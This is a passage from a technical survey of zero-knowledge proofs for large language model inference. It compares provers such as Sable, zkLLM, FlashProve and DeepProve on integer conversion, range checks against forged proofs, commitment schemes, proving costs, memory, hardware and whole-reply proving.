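The definition must also determine every table entry. When a function's true value lies very close to the boundary between two whole numbers, the program recomputes it to 60 digits so that two computers cannot produce different tables. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole conversion takes less than four minutes on one GPU.

Some inputs could push an intermediate value out of its permitted range, in which case the integer model has no output and an honest prover has to give up. Solberg ran the model on 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, such as random bytes or one token repeated 4,096 times, and no value left its range. Someone who knows the weights could still search for such an input, and a provider could use one as an excuse not to answer. If the weights are public, the customer can run the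 integer model to check whether the input really fails.

### Wrap-around and range checks

Modulo a prime p, a number larger than p is equivalent to a smaller one. Sable's prime is about 2.13 billion, and intermediate values in a language model can come close to that. A sum in one of its matrix products can have up to 2¹⁵ (32,768) terms, each the product of two 8-bit integers and therefore at most 127² (16,129). The sum can reach about 528 million, just under 2²⁹, which fits below the prime with room for negative sums. If one factor had 12 bits instead of 8, the sum could reach 2³³, about 8.6 billion, and its value modulo p would no longer determine the true sum.

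A dishonest prover could exploit wrap-around even when the honest values are small enough not to wrap around. After each matrix product, the integer model divides the sum by a power of two and rounds it to keep the numbers small. The prover commits to the rounded result, and the verifier checks it by multiplying back. If the prime is 17 and the model divides 9 by 4, the correct result is 2 with a remainder of 1, and the check is 4 · 2 + 1 = 9. But a prover could claim 6 with a remainder of 2, which is three times the correct result, and the proof would still pass because 4 · 6 + 2 = 26, which equals 9 modulo 17.

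A range check prevents this. If the result and the remainder must both lie between 0 and 3, then 4 times the result plus the remainder is at most 15. It can't reach 17, so only the true answer passes. The prover shows that a number is in range by looking it up in a table of all permitted numbers. In Sable, each rounded result needs one committed number and at least two lookups, one for the remainder and one for the result. Half of the rows in Sable's table exist only for range checks.

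It is easy to miss a case where a value can overflow the prime p. In Sable's normalization step, if a sum of squares is 130,050, multiplying it by 2¹⁴ gives p + 32,767. Modulo p, this equals 32,767, which is about 2 × 2¹⁴. Without a limit on the sums that may be scaled up, the prover could therefore treat 130,050 as about 2 and still satisfy every equation. Solberg tested a forgery of this type. Sable rejects it, but the same proof passes if the prover and verifier leave out the range check. A similar forgery, which exploited an overflow in the rounding of queries and keys, changed every token that a small test model generated.

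Larger primes allow larger intermediate values but make arithmetic slower. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime, and zkLLM, a 2024 prover for models with up to 13 billion parameters, uses one large enough to fit any intermediate value. Sable's 31-bit prime makes arithmetic faster, but the prover has to limit the model's precision and prove a bound on every value.

### How much accuracy an integer model loses

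Solberg compared three models with their integer versions and, as a reference, with their FP8 versions. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format that many providers use to save memory. For the first two measures, the models predicted each next token in the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in 145 windows of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the actual next token; a perplexity of 5 corresponds to a choice among five equally likely tokens. The other measures are MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 multi-step school mathematics problems.

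| Model | Version | Perplexity against 16-bit | Same greedy token as 16-bit | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit | | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Integer | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit | | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Integer | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
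| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | Integer | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer versions lose between 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points on the two tests, which is more than FP8 loses but probably too little for most users to notice. Their token choices differ from the 16-bit models' far more often than these losses suggest. Integer Qwen2.5-32B's greedy token differs from the 16-bit model's at 13.7% of positions, yet it matches the article's actual next word almost as often, at 60.4% of positions compared with 62.0% for the 16-bit model. Many of the differences must therefore occur where several continuations are plausible.

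Small numerical errors can also change a model's style. On GSM8K, integer Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling, step-by-step style ("Okay, let's see..."), while the 16-bit model began only 92 that way. Answers in this style were correct less often, and Solberg attributes most of the integer model's lost accuracy on GSM8K to the change in style.

The lookup tables do not cause the loss of accuracy. When Solberg replaced the integer softmax in Qwen2.5-32B with a floating-point one, perplexity did not improve. Wang's (2026) results in *NanoZK*, a prover that uses tables of 65,536 entries, agree with this. The average relative error was 0.021% for SiLU and 0.003% for the inverse square root, and perplexity changed by less than 0.0001 on models with up to 1.1 billion parameters.

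The accuracy loss comes from rounding the inputs of matrix products to 8 bits. Using 12 bits for attention's queries and keys closed 37% of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B, all of it for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and only 21% for Qwen3-32B, because a different matrix product caused most of that model's loss. The wider numbers would overflow Sable's current tables and bounds, so each attention score would need extra rounding and lookups. Solberg estimates that this would increase proving time for Qwen2.5-32B by 30% at 4,096 tokens and by 68% at 16,384.

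Rebalancing the scales of attention's queries and keys can improve accuracy without increasing proving time. In the Qwen3 models, these scales have some slack, which Solberg's program can assign to either. Giving all of it to the keys made their scale so coarse that they kept only about 2 useful bits out of 8 in most layers. Choosing a better balance for each group of heads removed 53% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B.

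According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, produces a greedy token that differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of WikiText-2 texts and 9.4% in another. These rates are lower than those for Qwen2.5-32B, but the models and texts differ, so the rates don't show that FlashProve's number format is better. FlashProve also starts from weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits, which may account for part of the difference. Solberg notes that FlashProve has no results on tests such as MMLU.

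### When the served model is not the proved model

Suppose a provider serves the ordinary floating-point model and later tries to prove its replies with the integer model. If the two models disagree at 6.8% of positions, and positions are treated as independent, the chance that they agree on all n tokens is 0.932ⁿ. This is 49% for 10 tokens, 3% for 50 tokens, and about one in 1.3 million for 200 tokens. At 9.4% disagreement, the chance for 200 tokens would be one in 375 million.

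These figures are rough because disagreements cluster where a model is unsure, and a model's own replies are usually more predictable to it than Wikipedia articles. But even a rate of 0.68%, a tenth of the measured rate, would be too high, because about three in four 200-token replies would contain at least one mismatch. For half of the replies to match completely, the models could disagree at no more than 0.35% of positions.

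An honest provider could therefore prove almost none of its longer replies. The failures could also leak information, because whether a reply can be proved depends on the model's hidden intermediate values. Song argues that someone who sends enough prompts and records which proofs fail can learn something about those values, even if each successful proof reveals nothing.

The provider can avoid all this by serving the integer model itself. Solberg wrote software that does so and timed it on one GPU with prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512. With one request at a time, integer Qwen2.5-32B generated 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for the FP8 version. With 32 requests at once, it took 39 seconds to process the prompts, compared with 15 for FP8, and its overall rate was 213 tokens per second, compared with 366. The 16-bit version reached only 196, partly because its larger weights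 left too little memory to handle all 32 requests at once. Serving the integer version is therefore practical, at least for Qwen2.5-32B, but a provider that already uses FP8 would need considerably more GPUs.

It would also have to persuade customers to accept a slightly different model, and evaluators would have to test that model. A safety evaluation of the 16-bit version does not automatically apply to an integer version that picks a different token at one position in ten. A related problem affects proofs about a network's general properties, such as fairness or resistance to small changes in the input. Baluta (2026) points out in *Azkaban* that earlier systems ran methods designed for exact real numbers in rounded field arithmetic, so a valid proof could certify a property that the network does not have.

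Alternatively, the provider could keep serving the floating-point model and the verifier could loosen the check. The verifier could, for instance, accept any token whose score in the integer model is close to the highest. A larger share of honest replies would then pass, but so would some dishonest ones, because a cheaper model often picks tokens that the advertised model also ranks near the top. The provider could also choose freely among the acceptable tokens. FlashProve's optional check of a whole reply is a compromise of this kind.

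### Proving floating-point arithmetic directly

It would be simpler for providers if the proof covered the floating-point calculation that their servers already run. Lookup tables would still work for activation functions, because a BF16 number has only 65,536 possible bit patterns and a table can list the exact output for each one.

Matrix products are the difficult part. If the hardware rounds after every addition, the result is no longer a sum of products, so sumcheck does not apply to it. The prover would have to account for each rounding. For 1,024 tokens and one of the larger Qwen matrices, that takes about a thousand times as many operations as sumcheck needs with exact integers.

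Song avoids this problem by allowing a margin of error. In FlashProve-Next, the server runs unchanged and records the inputs and outputs of its operations. The prover then recomputes a random sample of these operations in exact arithmetic and shows that each recorded output lies within the error that rounding could have caused. Every check starts from the recorded inputs, so errors do not build up from one layer to the next. In tests on five models, all 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix products passed.

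The permitted error for a sum depends on the absolute values of its terms, because large terms that cancel still leave large rounding errors. The provider must therefore commit to a second matrix derived from the absolute values of the weights, which increases the commitment's storage from 32 to 64 bytes per parameter.

The margin also lets a server cheat by skipping earlier tokens that receive very little attention, since this changes the output by no more than rounding error does. On the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, Song estimates that a server that knew exactly which tokens to skip could save 12–15% of the computation at 4,000 tokens and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more value from the attention step would roughly halve the saving at the shorter length and reduce it to 19–37% at the longer ones.

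Sampling leaves a larger gap. At Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass verification. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the exact bits the GPU produced. Their proposal concerns training, where an auditor needs to know which operations ran; for inference, they consider an integer stand-in acceptable. They would use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a general-purpose prover that executes a program and proves that it ran correctly, with special instructions for BF16 and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. To limit the amount of computation, the prover would check only randomly chosen entries of the matrices.

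This works only if the GPUs always add numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that enforcing a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6–8.2%. When several GPUs split a single matrix product and add up their partial results, the available settings for a fixed order reduce the data rate between them by 64–89%, so the researchers propose new software for that step. Their figures for proving overhead are estimates, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years.

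## Where proving time and memory go

Sumcheck and lookup arguments end in claims about the weights and intermediate values, which the prover settles by opening its commitments to them.

Provers for language models use two kinds of commitment scheme. One adds points on an elliptic curve and works in a finite field of about 256 bits. The other extends the data with an error-correcting code and hashes the result, which allows fields of only 31 to 64 bits. The choice affects how much computation each committed number takes, how large the proof is, and whether a quantum computer could forge it.

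### Sums of elliptic-curve points

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding five copies of a point g, for example, gives the point 5g. A computer can calculate such a multiple quickly even if the multiplier has 77 digits, but nobody knows how an ordinary computer could recover the multiplier from the result. Cryptographers call this the discrete logarithm problem.

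Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, base their commitments on this problem. Their system proves how well a secret model scores on text that an auditor picks after the company has committed to the weights. Everyone first agrees on one random point per column of a table: g₁, g₂ and so on. For each row, the prover multiplies every number by its column's point and adds up the results. For the matrix A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] from the sumcheck example, this gives two points:

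C₁ = 1g₁ + 2g₂

C₂ = 3g₁ + 4g₂

Suppose the prover has to show that A(2, 4) = 9. The verifier blends the points C₁ and C₂ with the weights that sumcheck gives the rows, and gets −C₁ + 2C₂ = 5g₁ + 6g₂. This is a commitment to the blended row (5, 6), which the verifier can compute without seeing any row of A. The prover then shows that the committed row gives −3 · 5 + 4 · 6 = 9 at column 4. To open the same commitment to another value, the prover would have to find a hidden relation between g₁ and g₂, which means solving a discrete logarithm.

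To keep the weights secret, the prover adds a random multiple of one more point to each row's sum. Otherwise, someone who guessed a row could recompute its point and confirm the guess.

The slow part is the long sum of multiplied points, called a multi-scalar multiplication. Processors handle 32 or 64 bits at a time, so multiplying two 256-bit numbers takes 64 multiplications of 32-bit words, and adding two points takes around a dozen such 256-bit multiplications. On an A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about 130 nanoseconds per weight.

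### Error-correcting codes and hash trees

Hash-based schemes start by adding redundant values to the data. Suppose the prover wants to commit to the numbers 3 and 5. It finds the line through them, 3 + 2X, and writes down its values at X = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Any other pair of starting numbers gives a different line, which can match this one at no more than one of the four positions. Sable does the same with columns of up to 8.4 million values, doubling the length of each. Two different columns then differ in at least half of their positions, so a few random checks are very likely to tell them apart.

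The prover then builds a hash tree over the extended values. To open the commitment, it repeatedly folds the extended data to half its length, using a new random number each time, until only 32 values remain. The verifier checks at random positions that each folded version matches the one before. A sumcheck uses the same random numbers to link the folding to the value that the prover claims.

Committing to each number takes a few dozen operations on 32-bit integers, and a single call to Sable's hash function processes 16 numbers. Solberg committed to about 350 million numbers in 13 milliseconds, or 0.04 nanoseconds each. This is over 3,000 times faster than the elliptic-curve figure, and Solberg's newer GPU accounts for only a small part of the difference. FlashProve, which uses a 64-bit field and hides the weights, falls in between at about 6 nanoseconds per weight.

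### Proof size, checking time and quantum computers

Elliptic-curve proofs can be small because a single point stands for a whole row of numbers. A zkLLM proof for the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B is 183 kB, whereas Sable's proofs for Qwen2.5-32B range from 135 to 346 MiB. At 4,096 tokens, every one of Sable's 153 random checks reveals four numbers from each of 32,600 columns. These numbers alone take up about 80 MB, more than half of the proof. Solberg therefore packs the data into as few columns as possible, even though this adds some padding that the prover must also commit to.

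Proof size depends on more than the family, however. Liang and colleagues use elliptic curves, and their proofs for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters are 17 to 20 MiB.

Xia and colleagues compared the two families more directly by proving the same transformer block on a CPU with three commitment schemes:

| Scheme | Family | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyrax | elliptic curve | 13.5 s | 5.8 s | 0.96 MB |
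| KZG | elliptic curve | 14.2 s | 6.1 s | 0.90 MB |
| Orion | hash-based | 9.3 s | 2.4 s | 6.56 MB |

Proving was about a third faster with Orion, the hash-based scheme, but commitments and openings took at most 5.5% of proving time with all three schemes. Most of the saving must therefore come from the rest of the proof. Orion ran in a field built from 31-bit numbers, which also makes sumcheck faster, while the other two schemes required 254-bit numbers throughout.

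A cheating prover with a large quantum computer could solve discrete logarithms and so open an elliptic-curve commitment to any value. Known quantum algorithms weaken hash functions much less, and Xia and colleagues call the hash-based family "plausibly post-quantum". The secrecy of the weights is less at risk, because the extra random multiple makes every row equally likely to produce any point on the curve. An elliptic-curve commitment therefore reveals nothing about the weights, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

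### Cost shares in six provers

Commitments are only one of several steps that take up proving time. To find out which step takes the most, Xia and colleagues ran six public provers on A100 GPUs, or on a CPU if the prover had no GPU version. They sorted every timed step into eight categories, including witness generation (recomputing the model's intermediate values for the proof), sumcheck, lookups, commitment and opening. They usually took the median of three runs, though some slow configurations ran only once or twice. The provers handle different models and tasks, so each category's share of the time is easier to compare across provers than the times themselves.

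| Prover | What it proved | Largest costs |
|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning step, 7B model, 64 tokens | Opening 47% |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning step, 7B model, 2,048 tokens | Lookups 27–39%, opening 26% |
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7B model, 1,024 tokens | Opening 36%, witness 32% |
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7B model, 2,048 tokens | Witness 44%, opening 26% |
| DeepProve | 0.27B model on a GPU | Sumcheck and lookups that its timers do not separate 45–63%, commitment 18–25% |
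| Expander | One transformer block | Sumcheck 80–85% |
| ZKTorch | One feed-forward block | Commitment 56% |

The sixth prover, VeriDP, handles only small networks and uses almost no resources for commitments. No single step uses the most resources in all six provers, and in VeriLoRA and zkLLM the most demanding step depends on the length of the text.

VeriLoRA proves one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the model's original weights fixed. Opening those fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, varying by less than 1%. Over the same range, the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds, and the time for the whole proof rose from 38 to 253 seconds. For a 13-billion-parameter model, opening the weights took 12.4 seconds, less than a second longer.

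Opening the weights would take about 370 seconds in total for 32 separate proofs of 64-token texts, but takes 11.5 seconds for a single proof over 2,048 tokens.

Witness generation takes a large share of proving time in zkLLM but a small share in Sable. Many provers run the model in ordinary arithmetic and then recompute everything in the finite field, which is much slower. The values in Sable's integer model stay below the prime, so the same fast programs that run the model can also produce the witness. Generating the witness for 4,096 tokens takes 42 milliseconds per layer. Sable does this three times, including once for the final random checks, which takes about 9% of the proving time in total.

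Verification can also be slow. VeriLoRA's verifier took between 11.6 and 39.7 seconds for the 7B model, up to 31% of the proof generation time.

### What better engineering removed from zkLLM

In these tests, zkLLM took 33.6 seconds to prove one of the model's 32 layers at 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds at 2,048. If every layer takes equally long, proving the whole model at 2,048 tokens would take about 25.5 minutes, nearly twice the 803 seconds that zkLLM's developers reported for a 13B model. However, Xia and colleagues used a revised version of the code and a slower variant of the A100.

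*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a much shorter time. In its test, zkLLM's public code took 388.3 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, for the entire inference of Llama-2-7B. The paper does not state how many tokens this covered, so the two results may be for very different amounts of work.

Xia and colleagues also tried to make zkLLM faster without changing the hardware or the proof system. Starting from 29.1 seconds for one layer and 1,024 tokens on a server that nobody else was using, they made four changes in turn:

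| Change | Effect on proving time |
|---|---|
| Keep the prover program running instead of restarting it for each stage | −2.3 s |
| Use Pippenger's method for sums of curve points | +1.3 s |
| Keep values as integers during witness generation | +2.2 s |
| Keep intermediate values on the GPU instead of writing them to disk | −1.3 s |

The final time was 29.0 seconds. Pippenger's method, a standard way to speed up multi-scalar multiplication, sorts the points into buckets so that many multiplications can share the same additions. Its fixed overhead means it saves time only on large sums. With it, zkLLM's three large openings took as long as before and the three small ones were 33% slower. The change to integers saved 4.8 seconds on another server, possibly because more programs were competing for its disk.

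Solberg cut the time to prove eight layers from about 23 to 16 seconds, mostly by removing points where the GPU had to wait for the host computer. For all 64 layers, these changes and a method for replaying the same GPU commands in each layer reduced the time from 134 to 101 seconds. This evidence comes from four changes to one prover, so it doesn't establish a limit on what engineering can achieve.

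In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues used, the proof does not depend on the actual values of the weights, so it still passed after they altered some of them. Fixing this security flaw might increase zkLLM's proving times.

### Why softmax takes so long to prove

Liang and colleagues broke down proving time by the type of operation in the model. They timed each operation on an A100 for a text of 512 tokens, using artificial data of the right dimensions, and added up the times according to how often each model uses the operation. For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the results were:

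| Operation | Proving time |
|---|---|
| All matrix products with weights | 4.1–6.0 s |
| Normalization | 2.6–3.1 s |
| Activation function | 3.0–5.0 s |
| Matrix products for attention scores | 4.6–10.3 s |
| Softmax | 56–64% of the total |
| Total | 41–59 s |

These proportions are almost the reverse of those for running the models. For 512 tokens, OPT-1.3B, one of the four models, performs about 670 billion multiplications with its weights but computes only about 200 million exponentials in softmax. Proving the softmax still takes at least five times as long as proving the products with weights, because sumcheck handles a whole matrix product at once, while lookups must cover every exponential.

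Liang and colleagues also use more complicated lookups than Sable, which finds each exponential in a single table. They split the input into digits and give each digit its own small table. For an input of 37, they would look up the exponentials of 30 and 7 and multiply the results. This keeps the tables small but requires several lookups for every score, plus a sumcheck to prove that the multiplication is correct.

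Softmax takes a much smaller share of Sable's time. In the main proving pass, which excludes the initial commitment and the final checks, Solberg measured about 13% for softmax at 4,096 tokens and about 30% at 16,384, where each token has more attention scores.

Proving time grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. Across 14 models, Liang and colleagues found that a 104-fold increase in parameters, from 125 million to 13 billion, raised the proving time only 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds. This is mostly because the number of attention scores also grows more slowly than the number of parameters. A typical model with 125 million parameters has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, while one with 13 billion has 40 layers with 40 heads each, so the number of scores grows about 11-fold.

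The ratio would probably be less favourable if the times included committing to the weights, which takes time proportional to their number. For the four smaller models, this took 138 to 206 seconds, several times as long as the proof itself, though the company has to do it only once per model. The proving times are also sums of separate benchmarks, with some values interpolated, so a complete proof could take longer.

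### Running out of memory

Moving data between the GPU, the host computer and the disk took at most 8% of proving time wherever Xia and colleagues measured it. Lack of memory was a more serious problem because it stopped some proofs altogether. VeriLoRA's fine-tuning step for a 13B model needs up to 56 GB at 2,048 tokens, which is too much for a 40 GB A100, but an 80 GB A100 finished it in 327 seconds. DeepProve failed on the 40 GB card with a model of only 0.27 billion parameters because the model's vocabulary is so large. It worked on the 80 GB card, but the host memory it needed rose from 60 GB at 64 tokens to 260 GB at 1,024.

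The intermediate values take up far more space than the model. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured the peak memory of zkGPT, a prover for GPT-2, at 240.5 GB for 64 tokens and 532.4 GB for 256 tokens. GPT-2's 124 million weights fit into half a gigabyte, so the larger figure is about a thousand times the size of the weights.

Large amounts of data also make it harder to speed up a proof by adding processors. With 16 processor threads, zkGPT took 160.5 seconds for 64 tokens. With 64 threads it took 141.1 seconds, and with 192 threads 147.7 seconds, because most of the threads were waiting for data from memory.

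Sanjaya and colleagues address both problems by splitting the model into parts and proving each one separately. The prover commits once to the values that pass from one part to the next. It then opens the same commitment in both proofs, which guarantees that the output of one part is the input of the other. Hashing normally forces the prover to work through the layers in sequence, but separate proofs have separate hashes, so the prover can generate them in any order or all at once. For GPT-2 with 64 tokens, the results were:

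| Method | Proving time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| One proof (zkGPT) | 147.7 s | 240.5 GB |
| 12 parts at the same time | 30.6 s | 211.1 GB |
| Parts one after another | 288.5 s | 31.9 GB |

A provider can therefore use the split to save time or memory, but hardly both. The additional commitments increase the prover's work by only 1 to 3%, and the 12-part proof is only 269 kB. At 256 tokens, Sanjaya and colleagues also divided the text, which cut the proving time from about 605 seconds for a single proof to 88.5 seconds with 48 parts. With 96 parts, the time rose to 110.9 seconds.

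Sable holds only one layer's values at a time, so its peak GPU memory is 37 GiB for a text of 4,096 tokens and 72 GiB for one of 16,384. The full witness for the longer text would take several terabytes. But the memory needed for a single layer grows with the text, and at 32,768 tokens a layer no longer fits on Solberg's 96 GB card.

### GPUs, tensor cores and custom chips

Almost every prover for large language models runs on GPUs, which AI companies already own. How much a faster chip would help depends on what limits each step. Xia and colleagues tested seven basic operations on an A100. Encoding for hash-based commitments reached about 75% of the card's memory bandwidth, so faster memory would speed it up. Sumcheck used 31 to 59% of the bandwidth but reached the card's limit on integer instructions started per second. Multi-scalar multiplication was also limited by arithmetic.

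In lookup arguments, threads mostly waited for one another while computing inverses in the finite field. This waiting depends partly on design, since Sable uses trees of fractions that need no inverses. Its largest lookup steps reach 83 to 88% of its GPU's memory bandwidth.

Most of a modern AI chip's computing power is in its tensor cores, which are units for low-precision matrix products. Provers can use them by splitting field elements into short pieces and rewriting sumcheck and encoding as matrix products. According to Xia and colleagues' review of 20 hardware designs, a system called TensorZKP used this method to run 36 times as fast as a GPU prover without tensor cores. A similar method for Google's AI chips made one common operation up to 10 times as fast as on an older GPU system, but multi-scalar multiplication was no faster.

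Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. They suit hashing because data can flow through a long chain of small circuits without returning to memory. One FPGA design for hash-based commitments was up to 264 times as fast as CPU software at committing, but only 3.85 times as fast for a complete proof.

Custom chips have the largest reported speedups, mainly because their designers often compare them with CPUs. PipeSC, a design for sumcheck, is up to 2,756 times as fast as CPU software but only about 5 times as fast as a GPU prover.

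### Amdahl's law

Making one step faster leaves the time for all the others unchanged. If a step takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

This formula is known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a proof takes 100 seconds, of which sumcheck takes 30. If sumcheck becomes 7.96 times as fast, it takes 3.8 seconds and the whole proof takes 73.8 seconds, which is only 1.36 times as fast.

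Chimera, a program that moves sumcheck to the GPU, made sumcheck 7.96 times as fast. Complete proofs became only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast, because the commitments now took the largest share of the time. Solving the formula for f suggests that sumcheck originally took 24% to 45% of the proving time, provided that the 7.96-fold speed-up applied in every case and moving the data added no delay. Even if sumcheck had taken no time, the proofs would have become only 1.32 to 1.81 times as fast.

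The same improvement would speed up some AI provers more than others. In Expander, where sumcheck takes 80 to 85% of the time, making sumcheck 7.96 times as fast would make the whole proof 3.3 to 3.9 times as fast. In zkLLM at 2,048 tokens, opening commitments ten times as fast would make the whole proof only 1.3 times as fast. Making witness generation ten times as fast too would raise this to about 2.7.

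Chip designers have so far concentrated on other operations. Nine of the 20 designs in the review mainly speed up multi-scalar multiplication or a transform that many general-purpose proof systems need. None focuses on lookups for non-linear functions, and only one speeds up witness generation. Only three of the design teams tested a neural network, and each used a convolutional network for images rather than a language model.

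A custom chip also takes years to develop, and proof systems have been changing faster. Within a few years, many developers have moved from elliptic curves to hash-based commitments and from 256-bit fields to much smaller ones, so a chip built for one type of proof could be obsolete before it goes on sale. Xia and colleagues therefore favour programmable designs and provers that run on the AI chips companies already have.

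## Proving a whole reply at once instead of token by token

A provider can save more time by making fewer proofs than by using faster hardware. A model writes a 500-token reply in 500 steps, and the first provers for language models needed a separate proof for each step. Newer ones cover all 500 steps with a single pass over the finished text. Proving times differ so much between the two approaches that estimates for the same prover, zkLLM, range from 13 minutes to 18 days.

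### Checking every token in one pass

Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat" and the model replies "on the mat", then stops. To write this, the model runs four times. It reads three tokens to pick "on", four to pick "the", five to pick "mat" and six to pick the stop token.

When the reply is complete, the prover can run the model once on all six tokens, which gives a list of scores after each token. With greedy decoding, "on" must have the highest score after "sat", "the" must have the highest score after "on", and likewise up to the stop token. If the model samples, each check also uses the random seed.

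The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the single pass gives the same scores as the four runs. For example, the scores after "sat" are the same whether or not "on the mat" follows. If a provider changed "the" to "a", all later scores would be computed from text the model never wrote, but the check after "on" would already fail. If every check passes, the first token is right, so the scores used to check the second token come from the right text and that token is right too. The same holds for each later token.

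*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the causal mask in this way. Rounding in the integer model could break the mask. If the rounding scale depended on the largest value in the whole text, a large value in a late token would change how earlier tokens round, and the single pass would no longer match the original steps. *zkAgent* avoids this by choosing its scales from the weights alone.

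A single pass also helps people who check a reply by running the model again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) states that a single pass often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does. Generation is slower because the GPU has to read the weights from memory again for every new token, as *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) explains.

### How the work grows with the length of the text

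If a prover makes a separate proof for each of T tokens, the first proof covers one token, the second covers two, and the last covers T. Together they cover

1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2

tokens, while a single proof covers T. For 512 tokens, this is 131,328 compared with 512, so all work that grows in proportion to the text shrinks by a factor of about 256.

Liang and colleagues describe a prover that works on a T × T grid of attention scores per head. Separate proofs require 1² + 2² + … + T² scores per head, or roughly T³/3, while a single proof requires T². A single proof therefore reduces the attention work by a factor of about T/3 rather than T/2.

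GPT-2 small is a convenient example because several provers support it. According to *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its activation function applies to 3,072 values per token in each layer. That makes 36,864 activation values per token and 144 softmax exponentials per pair of tokens:

| Length of text | Activation values, one proof | Exponentials, one proof | Both together, separate proofs | Saving |
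|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 2.4 million | 0.6 million | 90 million | 30-fold |
| 512 tokens | 18.9 million | 37.7 million | 11.3 billion | 200-fold |
| 1,024 tokens | 37.7 million | 151 million | 71 billion | 376-fold |

The exponentials outnumber the activation values beyond 256 tokens (36,864 / 144). If the prover skips the half of the grid that the causal mask hides, this threshold rises to about 511 tokens.

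Models avoid most repeated work during generation by storing the attention keys and values of earlier tokens. A prover could do the same and prove only the new token each time, but it would have to blend every weight matrix again for each token. GPT-2's layers contain 85 million weights, so 512 such proofs would take about 43 billion multiplications for the weights alone, compared with 85 million for one proof of the whole text. Each proof would also have to account for every read from the stored values. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) rejected this approach in *DeepProve* because it would take too much computation, and they certify the finished text instead.

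Tests of DeepProve show how much of a short proof is fixed work. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens raised the proving time for GPT-2 only about 1.8-fold, so the time per token fell by more than three quarters. Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on an A100 with Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google:

| Length of text | Proving time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
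| 64 tokens | 270 s | 4.2 s |
| 256 tokens | 509 s | 2.0 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 1,278 s | 1.2 s |

These texts were prompts without replies. Proving a 64-token prompt with a 512-token reply took 1,319 seconds, slightly longer than proving the 1,024-token prompt. This is probably because DeepProve pads the text to the next power of two, which for 576 tokens is 1,024. Similarly, a 64-token prompt with a 128-token reply took 519 seconds, about as long as a 256-token prompt. A text that ends just past a power of two can therefore take nearly twice as long per token to prove as one that ends just before it.

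For long texts, attention stops the time per token from falling further. Solberg proved four texts of 4,096 tokens together in 253 seconds and one text of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Both runs covered the same number of tokens with the same weights, but the long text had four times as many attention scores as the four shorter ones combined. The additional attention made the proof take 57% longer. The added time is still small compared with the time needed to prove thousands of tokens separately.

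### zkLLM and the 18-day estimate

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), who developed zkLLM, report three times for Llama-2-13B on one A100 with 40 GB of memory: 986 seconds to commit to the weights, 803 seconds to generate a proof and 3.95 seconds to check it. All their main tests used texts of 2,048 tokens, so the proving time per token was

803 s ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.39 s

Ong and colleagues read these figures differently. They took 986 seconds as the time to generate a proof and 803 seconds as the time to check it, and treated both as the cost of one new token. For a reply of 2,000 tokens, they calculated

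2,000 × 986 s ≈ 23 days to generate the proof

2,000 × 803 s ≈ 18 days to check it

Karvonen and colleagues correctly describe the first figure as commitment time and the second as proving time, but repeat both multiplications and conclude that such proofs are impractical. The 23-day figure has no basis under either approach, because a provider doesn't recommit to its weights for every token.

The 18 days would apply if the provider made a new proof for each token and padded every text to 2,048 tokens. Without padding, the early proofs would cover shorter texts. If proving time were proportional to length, the total would be about nine days, and fixed costs would raise it somewhat.

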